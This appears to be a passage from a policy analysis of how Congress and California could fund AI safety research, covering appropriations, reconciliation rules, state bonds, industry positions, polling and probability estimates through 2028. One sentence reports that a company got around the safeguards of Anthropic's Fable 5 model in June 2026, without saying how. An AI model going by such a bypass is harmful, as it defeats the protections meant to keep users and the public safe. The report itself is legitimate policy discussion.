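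Staged release limits how much money a bad plan can use up, as it did at the Human Brain Project. It also gives a government regular opportunities to stop funding the work. Legislators could reduce that risk by making each stage start automatically unless an independent panel voted against it. HHMI pays scientists for two more years after it ends their appointments, so they can look for other funding without closing their laboratories. An AI safety fund that copied this would spend some money on work it had decided not to continue, but it would keep more of its people.

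Expiry dates force legislators to review a program, but they can also end a good program through neglect. The CAISI section of Obernolte and Trahan's draft would expire after three years, before the benefits that Azoulay and colleagues measured would have appeared. It would be better to let the research priorities expire and keep the money. A law could cancel the institute's list of research topics every two years unless its scientists renewed it, while the funding continued for ten years. Congress would then lose an easy way to close an institute that was doing poor work, so the law would still need an end date.

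Outside review can catch problems that insiders have a financial incentive to overlook. Reviewers need some power, because their advice can otherwise be ignored. CIRM adopted only a few of the changes that a state watchdog recommended in 2009. But giving reviewers control of the money creates another group that can cut it off, and experts can keep old ideas in place as firmly as a statute can. NIH's review panels were harsher on applications from HHMI scientists than on those from the prize winners, even though the HHMI scientists were producing more highly cited papers. It would probably work best to let outside reviewers stop a program or reopen a competition, but not choose every project.

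A reserve for new topics would let a fund respond to unexpected problems without cutting grants it has already promised. Suppose a $100 million yearly fund puts $80 million into five-year grants with staggered starting dates and keeps $20 million for one-year grants on new problems. Once the fund is fully running, a fifth of the five-year grants will end each year, freeing $16 million. With the reserve, that makes $36 million a year available for new work, while four-fifths of the budget still goes to researchers with five years of guaranteed funding.

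The fund would have to define "new" loosely. When Congress asked NIH for research on Zika in 2016, NIH issued a broader call covering many dangerous viruses and bacteria, which more scientists could answer without leaving their fields. A reserve also takes $20 million a year from long grants to existing researchers. If managers save it for an emergency that never comes, Congress may treat it as money the fund doesn't need.

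## Which mechanisms could be enacted now?

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump will still have to sign whatever they pass. They will have 56 Senate seats, counting two independents, and about 259 of the 435 House seats, as Stevenson reports in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*

The filibuster and the president's veto limit what that majority can enact alone. The filibuster lets senators block most bills by refusing to end debate. Ending debate takes 60 votes, so Democrats need four Republicans for an ordinary bill. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

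A simple majority of senators could abolish the filibuster. Mesa's *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* reports that Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on December 1, has refused to say whether he would try. Without the filibuster, Democrats would no longer need the four Republican votes, but the president could still veto the legislation.

The pending AI bills also expire when the current Congress ends on January 3. Their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

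### A line in the yearly spending bill

Increasing CAISI's funding through a regular appropriation is the easiest change, because the administration has already asked for it. The Senate's 2027 bill for Commerce, Justice and science agencies totals $81.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Each bill has a spending ceiling, so appropriators would have to take CAISI's extra $17 million, only about 0.02 percent of the total, from something else.

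The timing is less certain. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, said in November that nobody was talking about finishing the yearly bills before "sometime in February or March" (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A stopgap can include exceptions to last year's funding levels, called "anomalies". The White House has asked for several, including money for missile defense and fighting wildfires. It could also ask for one for CAISI, which would be the fastest way to raise the center's budget.

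Congress has a good record of refusing Trump's cuts to science. For fiscal 2026, he proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million, but a House subcommittee proposed raising it by nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. Trump signed the final bill, which gave NIST more than either proposal. In *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) sees the same pattern in the House's 2027 bill.

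This pattern mostly does not hold for NIST's laboratories, however. Excluding projects that individual members chose, the House bill would cut NIST's funding from $1,184 million to $1,025 million, according to figures from Gates and Szakal. That is $171 million more than Trump requested, but only because the House kept a $175 million program for small manufacturers. The laboratories would receive $4 million less than he requested. *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that every Democrat on the subcommittee voted against the bill.

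University researchers have more at stake in the National Science Foundation's budget. The House would cut it by 20 percent, to $7 billion. The Republican-led Senate committee proposed a modest increase, to $8.8 billion (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). A Democratic House will probably move toward the Senate's figure.

### An ordinary statute for CAISI

A law establishing CAISI and authorizing more money for it needs 60 Senate votes and Trump's signature. It has support in both parties. Third Way, a center-left think tank, wants Congress to authorize at least $100 million a year. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), so does the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded. On the House Science Committee, both the outgoing chairman and the senior Democrat favored more than $20 million.

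Sexton draws on a June 2026 incident in which the government effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. A better-funded CAISI could have given the government a more systematic basis for its decision.

The broader AI bills differ in how much power they would give the government. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the House in July, relies on licensed private auditors but would let the Commerce secretary restrict a model in an emergency. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill that would let the government block the release of some models. The senators had not published a text by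 mid-September, and Thune and Cruz lose control of the Senate schedule and the Commerce Committee in January.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He argues that Republicans will be more willing to defy Trump and that AI companies will soften their opposition. This seems plausible, but the timeline seems too short, since Congress will also be finishing the 2027 budget then and negotiators have been unable to agree on who should run the tests.

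A user fee would have much better prospects if approval were compulsory, because frontier developers would then have the same reason to defend the fee as drug companies have to defend the FDA's user fees. Adding a fee to a bill that already creates the service is also easier than passing the fee alone.

### Could Congress cancel state fees?

The same federal bill could weaken state funding. Both the House and Senate drafts would override many state AI laws, which could also eliminate state fees that depend on those laws. California's proposed surcharge on audit fees, for example, would raise little if Congress ended the state's power to require audits.

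A federal ban on state AI laws could block state fees, depending on its wording. In 2025, the House voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. It exempted fees that were "reasonable and cost-based" and treated AI like other systems doing comparable work. A fee charged only to AI developers to support general research would probably have failed both conditions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

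The election has made a sweeping override of state laws less likely. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) says the result upended Republican plans for one, and Hashim expects narrower language in any bill that passes. Democrats would also be overriding laws in states they govern. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) says California's transparency law for frontier developers has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. But many Republicans and AI companies want an override in return for federal rules, so it will probably stay in the negotiations.

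State funding that doesn't depend on regulating AI is much safer from a federal override of AI rules. Such an override would be unlikely to stop California from buying computers, selling research bonds, or taxing the electricity used by all data centers.

### Taxes and mandatory money

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate change taxes and mandatory spending without 60 votes. Both houses first adopt a budget resolution, which tells committees how much to change spending or revenue and doesn't need the president's signature. The committees then write a bill. The Senate can debate it for at most 20 hours, so opponents can't block the final vote (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress can use the procedure only a limited number of times under each resolution.

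The Byrd rule limits what can go into the bill. It sets six tests, and any senator can object to a provision that fails one. If the objection succeeds, the provision comes out and the rest of the bill continues. By the time of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, the Senate had sustained 73 of 83 objections, in whole or in part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process*.

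Three of the tests matter most for AI safety:

- A provision must change spending or revenue. A law that only authorized CAISI would fail.
- Its budget effect can't be "merely incidental" to its purpose. Compulsory model testing would probably fail, even with a small fee attached.
- It can't increase deficits after the period the resolution covers, usually ten years, unless other provisions in the same title of the bill offset the cost.

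The last test would complicate drafting a permanent research fund. Suppose the Finance Committee's title contained an AI tax and the Commerce Committee's title created a fund that paid out $100 million a year forever. Even if the tax covered the whole cost, the fund would fail the test because the savings would be in a different title. The drafters could put both in one title, pay for the fund with a fee in the Commerce title, or end the payments after ten years.

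A temporary fund is therefore realistic under the rule. The 2025 reconciliation law is a precedent, since it gave the Energy Department $150 million to develop AI models for science without a yearly spending bill.

The current Republican House also requires members to offset new mandatory spending with cuts to other mandatory spending, so a tax increase doesn't count. Earlier Democratic majorities accepted either spending cuts or tax increases. If the new majority restores that rule in January, an AI tax could pay for safety research. The tax would have to raise more than the research costs, because official estimates assume that taxes on sales or production reduce income and payroll tax receipts by roughly a quarter of what they raise. A $100 million program would need a tax that raises about $133 million.

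A Democratic Congress could pass an AI tax through reconciliation in 2027, but Trump, who signed large business tax cuts in 2025, could still veto it. Ron Wyden, who is in line to lead the Senate Finance Committee, can hold hearings and refine his data center tax for a later president. Before 2029, the best chance is probably a bill Trump needs, such as an increase in the federal debt limit, which Congress may have to pass in 2027. Funding for safety research would then compete with everything else Democrats want in exchange.

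A federal endowment has the same problem at a larger scale. A ten-year fund would need $811 million, which Congress could provide through reconciliation, but few members have shown interest in paying for a decade of research all at once.

### California's new governor and the next ballot

California's Legislature can approve money for CalCompute by a simple majority, but the governor can veto that appropriation and still sign the rest of the budget. Funding therefore depends heavily on Newsom's successor, who takes office in January.

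In November 2025, California's Legislative Analyst's Office projected state deficits of about $35 billion a year starting in 2027–28. The state's income tax receipts rise and fall with the stock market, so an AI boom could improve that outlook and a crash could make it much worse. The CalCompute study required by statute would cost little in either case, but a cluster costing hundreds of millions of dollars would have to compete with schools and health care for funding.

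Democrats have had the two-thirds majorities that a surcharge on developers would probably need, but some will hesitate to tax an industry that supplies much of the state's revenue.

Bonds need approval from two-thirds of the Legislature and then a majority of voters. The science bond due on the March 2028 ballot has passed the Legislature, but bonds have struggled in March elections. Voters rejected a $15 billion school bond in March 2020, with 47 percent in favor, and approved a mental health bond in March 2024 with just over 50 percent.

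A citizens' initiative can bypass the Legislature, but it can appear only on a November general election ballot, so the next opportunity is November 2028. The signature requirement will also change, because it is 5 percent of the votes cast in the latest election for governor.

### What the companies say they would pay for

Frontier developers have been much more receptive to taxpayer-funded public testing than to compulsory charges. In October 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than 60 organizations that urged Congress to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law. Anthropic had already asked in 2023 for an extra $15 million for NIST's work on AI.

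Their records on fees and taxes vary:

- **OpenAI** has proposed a public wealth fund and paid into Britain's Alignment Project, but it opposed SB 1047, the California bill that at one stage included fees on developers. In 2025 it asked for federal protection from state laws for companies that work voluntarily with the government's testers.
- **Anthropic** asked California to remove from SB 1047 the agency that would have charged those fees. Its stated concern was the agency's power over safety rules, not the cost. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent of AI revenue, to be shared with the public. He did not reserve any of it for research.
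- **Google** wants an industry-funded standards body and also opposed SB 1047.
- **Meta** opposed SB 1047 too, and it successfully challenged its bill for supervision under the EU's Digital Services Act. It has funded campaign groups that oppose state AI regulation.

Trade groups representing Google and Meta sued to stop Maryland's tax on digital advertising in 2021. They would probably fight a state AI tax in much the same way.

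Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It wants a single national set of AI rules and has said much less about public research funding. According to Hashim, it lost the only competitive November race it entered, in South Carolina, while groups favoring AI safety did well. This should make members of Congress less afraid of industry spending, though one race is weak evidence and AI does not seem to have swayed many voters.

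### What the polls leave out

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two approaches to AI. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9 percent wanted faster development even if this meant fewer rules.

That question mentions neither taxes nor research. People can favor strict rules and expect the companies to bear all the cost, or they can want to tax AI companies and spend the money on displaced workers, as Casar and Kelly have proposed. A poll only about taxing AI companies would therefore overstate support for a safety research fund.

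A better poll would tell everyone that a tax would raise $100 million a year, then ask them to choose between safety research, job training, lower electricity bills and deficit reduction. It could also ask a separate random group whether they would support the tax if all the money went to research. Comparing the answers would show whether funding research makes the tax more popular or people support the tax just because they dislike the companies.

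Voters passed more than 30 local and state measures restricting data centers in November, Hashim reports, so many voters are willing to impose costs on the industry. On the same day, 54 percent of California voters approved borrowing for medical research. These results offer some indirect evidence of support for funding AI safety research, but they don't show that people would pay to study how AI systems behave.

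### Estimates through 2028

These estimates run through the end of 2028, a period that includes all of the next Congress. They are rough judgments based on the votes each mechanism requires and its support so far, so small differences between them don't mean much.

| Mechanism | Approval needed | Chance by end of 2028 | Event that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI receives at least $20 million in a yearly bill | 60 senators, president | 75% | A full-year stopgap at old levels |
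| CAISI receives at least $100 million in a yearly bill | 60 senators, president | 20% | A law requiring it to test every frontier model |
| Law establishing CAISI and authorizing its funding | 60 senators, president | 60% | A deal on overriding state laws |
| Federal user fee that CAISI can spend without a yearly vote | 60 senators, president | 15% | Compulsory approval of new models |
| Mandatory money for safety research from general revenue | 51 senators through reconciliation, president | 5% | A bargain over the debt limit |
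| Federal AI tax with a share reserved for safety research | 51 senators through reconciliation, president | 2% | Trump endorsing any AI tax |
| Federal endowment for safety research | 51 senators through reconciliation, president | 1% | A large one-time payment from AI companies |
| State money for the CalCompute study | Majority of Legislature, governor | 45% | The governor's May 2027 budget revision |
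| At least $50 million in state money for a CalCompute cluster | Majority of Legislature, governor | 12% | A large budget surplus |
| California surcharge for safety research | Two-thirds of Legislature, governor | 8% | A state law making verification compulsory |
| California's general science bond | Majority of voters | 50% | A well-funded opposition campaign |
| State bond or initiative reserved for AI safety | Majority of voters | 2% | A wealthy backer filing a measure by early 2028 |
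| International pool with agreed yearly shares | Agreement between a few governments | 10% | A second round of the Alignment Project |
| Treaty with assessed dues for safety research | Ratification by each member | Under 1% | The United States and China opening formal talks |

American membership in a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. Other governments could go ahead alone, but they haven't started negotiating.

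A serious AI accident would raise most of these numbers at once. It would probably help the yearly bill and the CAISI law most, because Congress could act on both within weeks. A recession would hurt the California proposals more than the federal ones, since the state has to balance its budget.
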